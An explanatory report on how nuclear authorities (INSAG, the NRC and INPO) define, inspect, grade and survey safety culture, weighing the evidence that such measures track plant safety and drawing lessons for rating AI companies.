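# Lessons from nuclear power's safety culture assessment for rating AI companies

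## What is safety culture, and how did nuclear authorities propose to judge it?

Safety culture is the set of shared attitudes and working habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when safety conflicts with other goals, such as output, deadlines or lower costs. The nuclear industry adopted the term after the April 1986 accident at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it through its expert advisers, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG). Two US bodies then worked on how to judge safety culture: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's regulator, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities founded in 1979 to inspect and grade one another's plants. All of these bodies had to judge from outside how much an organisation's people care about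 safety, and anyone who rates AI companies on safety has the same difficulty.

### The idea after Chernobyl

INSAG first used the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its summary of the international meeting that reviewed the Chernobyl accident. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) quotes the group's conclusion that formal procedures, even when properly reviewed, need to be accompanied by "the creation and maintenance of a nuclear safety culture". The NRC's investigators had made a similar point after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, when they wrote that the main deficiencies in reactor safety "are not hardware problems, they are management problems".

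INSAG's first account of Chernobyl focused heavily on the operators' mistakes that night. Its 1992 revision, INSAG-7, put more weight on the reactor's design and on the wider organisation that had designed, run and regulated it. By this account, safety culture can be weak in parts of the organisation far from the control room, and an assessor who watches only the operators will miss that weakness.

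INSAG's early reports left the meaning of "safety culture" open and gave no guidance on assessing it. The group set out to supply both in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), a short report usually known as INSAG-4. It defined safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". This definition covers both how an organisation arranges its work and how its people think, so neither good rules nor a sincere workforce is enough to show safety culture. It also calls for attention in proportion to significance, so a plant that focused on trivial issues while neglecting a serious fault would fall short, however many hours it spent on safety.

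### Reasoning back from the signs

Assessors cannot directly observe the attitudes that matter, such as dedication and a questioning habit of mind. INSAG reasoned that people who hold these attitudes act in ways that leave tangible signs, so an assessor can collect the signs and infer the attitudes from them.

INSAG looked for signs of safety culture at three levels. At the level of company policy, one sign is a written statement that safety overrides production when the two conflict. Among managers, one sign is that bonuses at an operating plant do not depend on output alone. INSAG also wanted managers to punish gross negligence, but never in a way that teaches people to hide their mistakes. Among individuals, one sign is that staff follow the procedure even when they know a quicker way. INSAG also considered the plant's own record, such as its unplanned shutdowns, its backlog of work orders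 and the time its safety systems spend out of service. It held that this record reflects the culture in the long term, but offered no data to support that claim.

Inferring attitudes from practices has a weakness that INSAG partly recognized. The group insisted that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. But then an organization can have the practices without the attitude, and an assessor who finds a safety policy on the wall and safety on the board's agenda has not yet learned very much. Some of the questions in the IAEA report's appendix handle this problem better than others. One is whether anyone can identify cases in which a person's attitude to safety decided a promotion. Another is what an operator would do on reaching a step in a written procedure that looked like a mistake. Questions like these are harder to satisfy with paperwork, though the assessor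 still depends on what people choose to disclose.

The appendix has more than 140 numbered questions, covering governments, regulators, researchers and designers as well as plants. INSAG meant the questions to prompt self-examination rather than serve as a yes/no checklist, because it reasoned that no list could be complete and no long list could fit every organisation. It also expected everyone in the industry to respond to a general description of good safety culture by saying "But this is what we do already". It therefore went into detail, since nobody can use a description that every organisation thinks it fits to tell good organisations from bad ones.

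INSAG's questions were open-ended, with no scores and no pass mark. Two plants that worked through the list honestly would end up with two sets of reflections and no way of telling which plant was better. This hardly matters for self-examination, but it matters a good deal to a regulator that has to treat plants alike and give reasons for its decisions.

### A statement without force

Twenty years later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out its own view in its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011). NRC staff adapted INSAG's definition, and a workshop of industry representatives, medical users of radioactive material and members of the public agreed on the final wording. The statement defines safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result from "a collective commitment by leaders and individuals to emphasize safety over competing goals", so as to protect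 people and the environment. This definition is more explicit than INSAG's that safety can conflict with other goals. The NRC also listed nine traits of a positive safety culture.

| Trait | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Leadership safety values and actions | Leaders show their commitment to safety in what they decide and do |
| Problem identification and resolution | Staff find, evaluate and correct safety problems promptly |
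| Personal accountability | Everyone takes responsibility for safety |
| Work processes | The planning and control of work maintain safety |
| Continuous learning | People look for ways to learn about safety |
| Environment for raising concerns | Staff can speak up without fear of retaliation |
| Effective safety communication | Communication keeps its focus on safety |
| Respectful work environment | Trust and respect run through the organisation |
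| Questioning attitude | People avoid complacency and keep challenging existing conditions |

The last of these, "questioning attitude," was added late. NRC staff wanted to address complacency, and a 2010 INPO survey of plant personnel supported that wording.

The policy statement sets out what the Commission (the NRC's governing board) expects, but the agency cannot enforce it against a plant. The NRC added that the traits "were not developed to be used for inspection purposes". It also said "The NRC will not monitor or trend values", a limit that later became important. Each organisation was responsible for its own values, while the NRC would continue to monitor performance, which might reveal problems in the culture. The NRC's brochure *Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2012) applied the same rule to the nine traits.

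Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, complained that the NRC had declared safety culture important but required nothing, so that a plant with none of the nine traits was as acceptable to the agency as a plant with all of them. Some commenters on the drafts of the policy statement had already asked how the NRC would enforce it. The Commission replied that it could still make a rule, but that for the time being it considered a policy statement "a more effective way to engage stakeholders". It left the details of implementation for later because the organisations it regulates are so varied, including hospitals and industrial radiographers as well as reactors.

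The Commission's reply is about winning cooperation and does not address Lochbaum's point. He is right about the statement, but he is less convincing if he means that the NRC has no power over the conduct that the traits describe, because its inspectors regularly cite plants for poor work control and ignored procedures. Lochbaum also criticized the regulator itself. He had obtained the report of a focus group at the NRC's regional office in Texas, where staff described retaliation after confidential complaints and an unwritten rule against formal dissent. The testimony comes from some employees in one office, but it is relevant because INSAG had said that an effective safety culture should pervade the regulator too.

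### What the NRC inspects instead

The NRC already had a less direct method. In 2002 investigators found that the reactor vessel's steel lid at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had seriously degraded, and they traced this in part to weaknesses in the plant's safety culture. According to the NRC's *Safety Culture Common Language*, published in March 2014, the agency responded in 2006 by adding signs of safety culture to the Reactor Oversight Process, its system for setting how closely it supervises each reactor.

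Under this system, inspectors record a shortcoming in a plant's performance as a finding and grade its importance for safety by colour, from Green for very low through White and Yellow to Red. Every quarter, the NRC uses the findings and performance figures reported by the plants to place each reactor in one of five columns. Plants in column 1 receive only routine inspection. The NRC adds inspections and other measures as a plant moves towards column 5, which means unacceptable performance. The NRC's report to Congress, *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), put the share of Green findings at about 99%. A Green finding does not move a plant out of its column, so the NRC uses a label to let such findings inform its view of the organisation.

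Suppose, to use an example from Morrow and colleagues, that a maintenance worker does a job without an approved work order. The inspector records a finding, probably a Green one, and then asks what contributed most to the lapse. If it was a general weakness in how the plant controls work, the inspector attaches a cross-cutting aspect, a label for a weakness that could show up in many parts of the plant. The aspects belong to three areas: human performance, the identification and resolution of problems, and the "safety conscious work environment", which concerns whether employees feel free to raise concerns. Under the rules of 2011, four findings with the same aspect within twelve months could make a theme. If the NRC then doubted that the plant was doing enough about the theme, it declared a "substantive cross-cutting issue". A missing work order, trivial in itself, could therefore become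 evidence about the organisation. This is INSAG's reasoning, except that the NRC mostly starts from failures.

In workshops with the industry between 2011 and 2013, NRC staff took the nine traits, added a tenth (decision-making) and broke them down into 40 attributes. The NRC then began to use parts of this vocabulary in its oversight process, and within three years inspectors' labels were partly based on the traits. This is slightly at odds with the policy statement, because the Commission had said the traits were not for inspection.

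Allegations, many of which come from people who work at a plant, are another kind of evidence. The NRC uses "allegation" to mean an unverified claim that something in regulated work is improper or inadequate, and anyone may submit one. Morrow and colleagues suggest that a sharp rise in allegations can mean that staff have lost confidence in the plant's own channels for raising concerns or no longer feel safe using them. A low number is harder to interpret, because workers may be content or may be afraid to speak up.

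### The labels after 2026

The weak point of the labels was that inspectors had to choose among 23 of them. When someone works without a work order, they may have ignored a procedure, a supervisor may have been pressing for speed, or the planning office may have been slow, and each explanation leads to a different label. Two inspectors could divide four similar lapses among three labels, and then no theme would appear.

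The NRC first raised the bar. By October 2024, when the agency issued an earlier edition of its assessment manual, the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, a theme took six findings with the same aspect within four quarters. Alternatively, it took 20 findings in human performance, or 12 in the identification and resolution of problems, whatever their aspects. Then the Commission dropped the aspects altogether. Its decision of 26 January 2026, which Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded as the Commission's secretary, has inspectors label a finding by area only, which cuts the choice from 23 labels to three. The current manual, the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), dates from 14 May. The route through six like findings is gone from it, and the totals of 20 and 12 remain. (For the work environment area a single finding within 18 months is still enough.)

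The missing work order now counts toward a threshold of twenty human performance findings of any kind. Inspectors will presumably disagree less, because all three explanations of the lapse fall in the same area. But a theme will no longer show what the findings have in common. Themes should also become rarer, whatever is happening in the plants, because inspectors will have fewer hours and record fewer findings while the thresholds stay the same. On 25 March 2026 the Commission approved a leaner inspection programme. This and related changes cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Under new screening criteria, inspectors will also document fewer findings of very low significance, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight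 Process* (2026). The Commission told its staff in January to reconsider the thresholds, but the May manual kept the old figures.

The commissioners disagreed about this, and their written votes show how unsettled the matter still is after forty years. David Wright, then chairman, called the programme "too subjective" but warned that without it no element of the oversight process would capture safety culture. He therefore voted against the change and asked the staff to look for objective ways to evaluate culture (Wright 2025, *Notation Vote Response Sheet*). Crowell also opposed the change, arguing that the labels give early signs of declining performance (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*). Marzano accepted labels by area and wanted a more objective test for a theme (*Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*).

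Ho Nieh, who has since become chairman, took nearly the opposite position to Wright. *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (Nieh, 2025) cites staff reviews from 2014 and 2020 that found the programme did not deliver what the NRC intended and that inspectors often spent great effort on matters of low significance. Nieh cautioned against searching for objective measures of culture because the agency has few people trained in behavioural science, and the January decision contains no instruction to look for them.

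The NRC examines culture directly only after a plant's performance has slipped. Under changes made in 2006, it considers whether a plant in column 3 needs a specific evaluation of its safety culture, and it can carry out its own assessment of a plant in column 4. For 2025, according to NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of the 95 reactors under the process were in the highest performance category and the other five were in the second, so none ended the year in a column where the NRC would examine its culture directly. This distribution could mean that the industry runs its plants well, or that the scale is too coarse to separate a good plant from a merely adequate one, and the figures alone cannot settle which. For plants whose culture the NRC does not examine directly, Nieh relies on the resident inspectors and on industry organisations that, in his words, "more closely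 monitor station and corporate safety culture", presumably including INPO.

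## How does INPO grade a nuclear plant, and why do companies act on the grade?

INPO is older than the term "safety culture". The utilities set it up in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Two months earlier, the presidential commission that investigated the accident had called for strict regulation but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

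### Hostages of each other

Utilities had a selfish reason to comply with INPO. An accident at one company's plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, including those that ran their plants well. Joseph Rees named this predicament in the title of *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Officials said that before Three Mile Island each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". After the accident, every utility had reason to care how the others trained their operators and to pay someone to check.

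The arrangement is unusual because the utility chief executives who make up INPO's board have also given it authority over their own companies. Every company licensed to build or run a US nuclear plant has belonged to INPO from the start. INPO executive Jeff Place was still warning in a 2026 interview (Gallier, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*) that a significant event at any plant, including a newcomer's, "creates challenges for the entire industry".

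### One evaluation from start to finish

After BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a US government commission looked for dangerous industries that had become safer. Its *Lessons Learned* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) gives a detailed account of INPO's inspection process as of January 2011, when INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every 24 months.

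The team had about 20 people. A third were INPO's permanent inspectors, who each did four or five inspections a year. Another third were utility employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months. The rest were working staff from other companies who joined for one inspection and could take what they learned back to their own plants. The commission wrote that these visitors could not come from the utility under inspection, although INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) lists peers from the host utility on the team.

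The evaluation took five or six weeks. The team spent two weeks preparing for the visit and studying data the plant had sent ahead, then two weeks on site. It spent another week reviewing its findings and writing the report, and perhaps one more going over the report with INPO's president.

On site, the evaluators mostly watch people work. When 20 of them visited the Nine Mile Point plant in New York State in 2021, they followed jobs in every group at the site, according to a union notice by Bradshaw and Gaebel (2021). Evaluators also watch operators handle staged emergencies in a control-room simulator and, where they can, a real start-up or shutdown. They look at figures too, such as the workforce's radiation dose.

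INPO's report sets out the plant's strengths and areas for improvement. The preliminary findings at Nine Mile Point, for example, listed five strengths and two areas for improvement. INPO does not write the report as a checklist because it does not want plants to tick boxes. The plant has to reply with the actions it plans, and later teams look at whether those actions worked. INPO also shares useful lessons with other utilities without naming the plant.

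Safety culture is only one of the things the team examines. INPO expects evaluators to consider it throughout the evaluation, and they discuss it with the utility's chief executive at the closing meeting. In 2007 the team examined six subjects that cut across departments, including safety culture and equipment reliability, and six departmental subjects, including maintenance and chemistry. The team included its view of the culture in a summary of the organisation's effectiveness. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) holds that one can determine whether a station "tends toward one end of the continuum or the other", which is a much coarser judgement than a score.

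### What the number means

INPO gives each plant a number for its overall performance, a practice that began after the inspections did. At the 1983 workshop for chief executives, INPO gave each of them a set of indicators for their plants, including an overall assessment based on the evaluations and the judgment of INPO's managers. INPO recalled that utility managers wanted to know more precisely where they stood. The assessment eventually became a grade from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a plant whose margin of safety is substantially reduced.

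So the grade began as an informed opinion, and INPO's descriptions of the levels still read like one. Plants graded 1 or 2 have strong leaders, are self-critical and keep their equipment in exceptional condition. At plants graded 3 or 4, leaders may not set high standards, or equipment problems may be widespread. A 3 alone therefore doesn't show whether a plant's problems are with its leadership or its equipment.

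In January 2011, according to the commission, about 40% of the grades were 1s, 40 to 50% were 2s and 10 to 15% were 3s or 4s. INPO had last given a 5, which triggers a shutdown, in the late 1980s. That may be why the union notice describes a four-point scale. INPO had kept raising its standards while the number of plants in the top two grades stayed about the same, so these shares are a poor guide to whether plants were getting safer.

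INPO still uses the five-point scale, according to its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which INPO wrote in January 2025 and the NRC published in May 2026. Visits still come about every two years, but since 2021 they have alternated between large and small. The large visit is a peer review by some 18 to 25 people under the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international body that operators formed after Chernobyl. The small visit, which INPO calls a continuum site visit, has a core team of four, and INPO adds people if the plant's performance calls for it. The small visit ends with a grade from 1 to 5.

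Between visits, INPO staff follow each plant's data and assign the plant to a category that determines how much attention it gets. Place told Gallier that just under 70% of stations were in the lightest category, and that INPO wanted 90% there by 2030. The new system saves good plants a lot of work. But INPO looks least closely at the plants where it expects the fewest problems, so a plant whose problems don't show up in the data could well get the team of four.

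### Why chief executives respond

INPO cannot fine a utility or take away its licence, so it relies on other kinds of pressure, including the opinion of other chief executives. It holds a conference for them each year. In the account from 2011, INPO's president took the 26 utility chief executives into a private room, without their staff, and told them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Others with low grades would typically describe what they were doing about the causes, and their peers might offer to lend them people. At the dinner, in front of everyone, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. A former chief nuclear officer compared this recognition to receiving an Academy Award.

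The commission wrote that the closed meeting is meant to present the facts, not to shame or punish. But poor performers probably still find it embarrassing. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes the session as a forced ranking from best to worst, and one chief executive spoke of having "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

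The grade also affects what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, covers losses at the plant itself, such as property damage, decontamination and interrupted power production, and charges less for sites with top grades. The commission called this incentive "tremendous" but gave no figure for the discount. In 2011 NEIL could view the grades at INPO's office at least once a year but received no copies. The threat of losing cover may matter more than the discount. No utility has ever left INPO, but one that did would have to show NEIL how it would arrange equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending its cover.

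Companies also have reason to act on INPO's findings because the NRC, which can order a plant to shut down, may soon learn of them. When INPO finds something that the law requires a utility to report, it tells the utility first and makes sure the NRC learns of it if the utility doesn't report it. In 2011, INPO also notified the NRC when it found serious problems at one plant.

INPO has often not needed to go that far. Its president, Jim Ellis, told the oil spill commission in August 2010 that in its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or to delay starting them, until they had resolved specific safety problems (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*).

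Persuasion did not work at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported safety problems throughout the plant, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which scheduled more inspections, met company officials and sent letters saying how worried it was. According to the commission, these concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant shut. Philadelphia Electric then submitted a restart plan, which an industry panel convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. INPO criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

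The commission presents this as the moment when INPO earned its authority, and the industry seems to have seen it the same way. But more than three years passed between the first reports and the dismissals, and INPO's private warnings did not get the problems fixed before the regulator closed the plant. The industry's disapproval had the most effect after the closure, when the company needed permission to restart and its peers argued against it. The commission does not cite insurance as a factor in the case.

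### Why the grades are secret

INPO designed its system so that the public learns none of this at the time. A plant's grade goes to its managers and chief executive, the other chief executives at the conference, and NEIL. In 2007 INPO also encouraged plants to let the NRC read their evaluations on site. Members agree not to pass the reports to anyone else.

Some of INPO's assessments become public anyway. The 2021 union notice, which was publicly available on the union's website, gave Nine Mile Point's grade as 2. Documents that the NRC (2020) released include more than a dozen INPO evaluations from 1981 to 1983, before INPO had its numerical grade. The NRC (2026), by contrast, announces the results of its own assessments every year.

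INPO argues that secrecy lets people speak more freely. Its evaluators rely on plant staff to tell them about shortcuts and near misses, and INPO says staff would tell them less if outsiders could misuse the reports. The chief executives, too, can probably admit to a bad plant more easily in a closed meeting than in front of investors.

A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, challenged this secrecy in court. It used the Freedom of Information Act to seek plant safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC and that drew on candid comments from employees. In a letter refusing to release INPO reports, the NRC had argued that publication would make such information harder to obtain in future. An appeals court twice reversed a district court's rulings in favor of secrecy, according to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991).

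On 21 August 1992 the full appeals court reconsidered and sided with the NRC. According to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the court held that the Act does not require the government to disclose commercial or financial information that someone has provided voluntarily and would not customarily release to the public. The Department of Justice explained that the court kept an older and stricter test for information that the government requires. INPO's reports were protected because INPO provided them voluntarily. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993.

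One drawback of INPO's secrecy is that the public may not learn about potential safety problems. *NRC's Relationship With INPO* (1991), a report by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, found that about 12 times in two years the NRC did not issue its own notice about a potential safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry. The plants knew about the problem each time, but the public may not have, because NRC notices are public and INPO's reports are confidential.

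Outsiders also have to rely on INPO's own account of the industry's progress. INPO wants to halve the number of what it calls consequential events, which it regards as precursors of more serious ones. In a chapter from January 2025, INPO acknowledged that this "is proving to be challenging". A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual target every year. Both statements could be true if the early targets were easy, but outsiders cannot check because INPO keeps the plants' event reports on a members-only website.

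### Who pays for the inspections

The Union of Concerned Scientists, for which Lochbaum wrote, has at times criticised INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants with too little rigour and scepticism. It has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for its services. Dues from member companies provide most of INPO's budget of about $110 million, and the companies' chief executives sit on the board that approves those dues.

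This is a fair worry, but the utilities fund INPO jointly, each paying according to how many sites and reactors it has. A plant that dislikes its grade cannot switch to a more lenient inspector, and the other members want to hear about a bad plant before it harms them. The protection is weaker when all the members want the same thing. If a higher standard would cost every utility a lot of money, or if the whole industry has overlooked some danger, it is hard to see which member would push for a change. INPO does have a council of people from outside the industry, but it can only advise the board, not overrule it.

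The industry's record did improve. Ellis told the commission that in the 1980s a typical US reactor produced about 63% of the power it could have and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced about 91%, and the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six. The commission concluded that INPO "does appear to have helped".

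The figures support little more than that cautious wording. Every utility joined INPO and none has left, so there are no plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC was also changing its own methods over the same years, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* gives those reforms a role in making the industry safer. Utilities also had a commercial reason, independent of INPO, to keep their reactors running. A better test of the grades would be whether plants with poor grades later had more trouble than plants with good ones, but outsiders cannot easily run that test while INPO keeps the grades secret.

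## Do measurements of safety culture track how safe a plant is?

Although INPO keeps its grades secret, it let researchers test one of its staff surveys. In the summer of 2010, it asked workers across the US industry about safety at their plants and shared the answers with the NRC. Morrow and colleagues, two of whom worked at the NRC and one at INPO, compared each plant's survey score with its performance that year and the next.

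Earlier evidence was limited. *Safety Culture: A Survey of the State-of-the-Art* (Sorensen, 2002) reviewed the research for an NRC advisory committee and found that evidence linking management and organisation to safety was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. Researchers had not yet identified reliable indicators of safety culture.

### The 2010 survey

INPO chose about 100 people at random at each site and emailed them a link to the survey. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers, or about 46 per site. The respondents came from 63 sites, all but two in the country. One of the missing sites was already preparing for another survey, and an administrative error left out the other.

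Respondents rated statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers cut the original 110 statements to 60 by dropping near-duplicates and statements that many people had skipped or could not answer. The 60 fell into nine groups, or factors, such as management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns and the quality of training. The average answer was 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree".

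The paper's variance test implies that only about 6% of the variation in people's overall scores was between plants, and the rest was among colleagues at the same plant. A plant's average was still fairly stable because it combined dozens of answers, but an assessor who talked to only three or four people would learn more about them than about the plant.

The researchers compared the scores with eleven measures of performance. In the table, a negative correlation means that plants with higher scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a result that would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if there were no relationship. The last column gives the share of the variation in 2011 performance that all nine factors together explain, adjusted for luck.

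| Performance measure | Correlation with overall score, 2010 | Correlation with overall score, 2011 | Explained by the nine factors, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* | 6% |
| Allegations to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* | 39% |
| Findings with a cross-cutting aspect | −0.39* | −0.20 | none |
| Of these, in human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 | none |
| Of these, in identifying and resolving problems | −0.37* | −0.27* | none |
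| Substantive cross-cutting issues | −0.23 | −0.26* | 4% |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* | none |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* | 15% |
| Human error rate | −0.36* | −0.22 | none |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* | 11% |
| Workplace accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 | 10% |

Squaring the correlation of −0.37 gives about 0.14, so differences in survey scores account for about 14% of the variation in shutdowns in the same year. For shutdowns in the following year, they account for about 7%. The rest reflects things the score does not capture, including luck. These relationships are modest but in line with other industries, where reviews cited by Morrow and colleagues put the correlation between safety surveys and accidents or injuries at between −0.22 and −0.39.

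The overall score never correlated significantly with the workplace accident rate, although the correlation was very close to significant in 2011, and two of the nine factors did correlate with the accident rate that year. The accident rate covers injuries to staff, such as a fall that keeps someone off work, which may have little to do with how well people look after the reactor.

One factor, "questioning attitude", had some of the strongest results, correlating with allegations at −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. One site had 66 allegations in 2010, when the average was six, and a single extreme site can badly distort a correlation. But that site probably doesn't explain the result, because the correlation was stronger in 2011, when no site had more than 16 allegations.

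This result's connection to safety is less clear. An allegation is often a worker's complaint about the plant, and a survey answer is a worker's opinion of it, so the correlation mostly suggests that two ways of collecting workers' opinions give similar results. Cross-cutting aspects have a similar problem because they record an inspector's opinion of the organisation's weaknesses. Shutdowns and water chemistry are better tests because they depend much less on anyone's view of the culture. The survey correlated reasonably well with both, and its correlation with chemistry was stronger a year later.

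The "personal responsibility" factor was unrelated to most of the performance measures. It contained statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and the average answer was 6.54 out of 7. When nearly everyone at every plant agrees, the answers cannot distinguish one plant from another.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Morrow and colleagues tested 220 correlations between ten scores (the overall score and the nine factors) and eleven measures in each of two years. If the scores and measures were unrelated, about 11 correlations would still look significant at the 5% level. The researchers report 97 as significant, so chance alone is a poor explanation. But the 97 are far from independent, because the factors overlap so much. Management commitment, for instance, supplies 20 of the 60 statements and correlates with the overall score at 0.98. People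 who think well of their managers seem to think well of most other things at the plant too.

The paper's most impressive figures should be read with more caution. In one equation, the nine factors together explained between 23% and 52% of the variation in nine of the eleven measures in 2010. However, nine factors made of random numbers would explain about 15% of the variation among 63 plants, because an equation with that many factors can partly fit the data by chance. The adjusted figures, which correct for this, are 6% or less for seven of the eleven measures in 2011, and large only for allegations.

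The survey's overall score correlated significantly with six measures in the same year and seven in the next, but the adjusted figures are much less encouraging. These results probably mean that the overall score has some predictive value, but that the nine factors add little to it when forecasting the following year.

The study also doesn't show that a better culture makes a plant safer. INPO ran the survey between June and August, but the 2010 figures cover the whole calendar year, so some of the shutdowns had already happened when people answered. Those shutdowns could have lowered their opinion of the plant. The 2011 figures avoid that problem, but a third factor, such as old equipment or a tight budget, could still produce both unhappy staff and more shutdowns. Morrow and colleagues say that their design cannot establish cause. They also say that there is no established threshold for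 a healthy culture, so a plant's average of 5.6 can't be read as a pass or a fail.

The nuclear study covered 63 sites, enough for a correlation of about 0.25 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With seven companies, the correlation would have to be about 0.75, far stronger than any in the nuclear data. If the true correlation were 0.37, as it was for shutdowns, a study of 63 sites would detect it about 85% of the time, but a study of seven companies would do so only about one time in eight. An earlier study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, which Morrow and colleagues describe, had this problem. Its correlations were in the expected direction, but none was significant. Anyone who scored seven AI companies and found no relationship with later incidents would learn almost nothing about whether the scores were any good.

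### A plant with a clean record

The survey study uses the plants' records as the standard for judging opinions, but the records can be wrong too. The NRC learned this in March 2002, when workers at Davis-Besse found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked from a cracked tube and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin lining not designed to hold the pressure kept the water in. The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years.

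GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that the NRC considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer over those years. The plant received only green assessments from April 2000, when the Reactor Oversight Process began, until the discovery. Yet there were signs of trouble. Staff had seldom needed to clean the building's air coolers before 1998, but they cleaned off acid deposits 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Rust also turned up in the radiation monitors' filters. But the total unexplained leakage stayed well below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, and the leak that did the damage was probably about a fortieth of that limit.

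The good rating also made the problem harder to find. The NRC's regional office was short-staffed and busy with plants it considered worse, and it gave supposedly good performers much less attention at its assessment meetings. Inspectors tend to find fewer problems at a plant they examine less, which helps the plant keep its good rating.

The plant's own auditors did no better. After the refuelling shutdown in 2000, they praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in making sure that the lid was thoroughly cleaned. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, it had not been thoroughly cleaned. The auditors had relied on a written report without looking at the lid or the videotapes of it, on which staff can be heard talking about "mountains" of boron. Some outside reviewers had noticed the plant's long history of leaks but had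 not connected the signs.

The NRC objected in a letter to GAO that a draft of GAO's report did not give a balanced account of the NRC's actions (NRC 2004). But the NRC's own task force had already concluded that the agency failed to bring together what it knew, and that the plant's reputation as a good performer may have contributed.

Davis-Besse was not a failure of safety culture measurement, because the NRC's inspections and performance figures did not directly assess culture at the time. If anything, the case supports trying to measure it. But it also makes a plant's NRC record a less reliable check on safety culture surveys. If INPO had surveyed Davis-Besse in 2001 and the staff had given it a low score, the plant's clean NRC record would have made that score look like an error in a study like the one by Morrow and colleagues.

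### Good scores before an accident

In some cases, the survey itself also seems to have been wrong. On 28 November 2004, the Norwegian company Statoil, now Equinor, lost control of a gas well at its Snorre Alpha platform in the North Sea. Staff there had answered a safety culture survey the year before. Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compared its results with two investigations of the blowout. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) describes the relationship between the survey and the investigators' findings as "inverse".

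Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) summarises the company's own analysis, which found weaknesses in organisation, management, systems and work processes. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blame a culture of optimising business performance but credit the crew's imagination with the recovery. If they are right, the survey may have been partly accurate. The people on the platform could have been as capable and committed as their answers suggested, while decisions about planning and cost put them in danger.

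In 2013, Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. A few weeks later, one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor while taxiing. The questionnaire had 28 items, each with five descriptions of working life, ranging from the least to the most mature safety culture. Respondents chose the description that best fitted their squadron, without knowing which was supposed to be best. The squadron scored as very mature in how it balanced safety against the mission and in how it handled rule-breaking, but the accident investigators named both as causes of the accident.

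The mismatch is striking, but the paper's title overstates the finding. The study covered one accident, and only 31 of the squadron's 76 members responded. The researchers took the most common answer to each item as the squadron's culture, which ignores minority answers, and on one item 32% of respondents chose a description in which people also broke rules for operational advantage. The researchers also decided for themselves which of the investigators' findings matched which item.

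A more basic problem is that both comparisons exist only because an accident happened. Researchers don't write papers about squadrons that score well and then have an uneventful year. To show that good scores predict accidents, one would need to compare how often accidents follow good scores and bad scores. The two cases do show that a good score doesn't guarantee safety, which is consistent with the weak correlations in the nuclear data. If survey scores account for 14% of the variation in shutdowns, many plants with good scores should still have bad years.

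### What assessors can do about it

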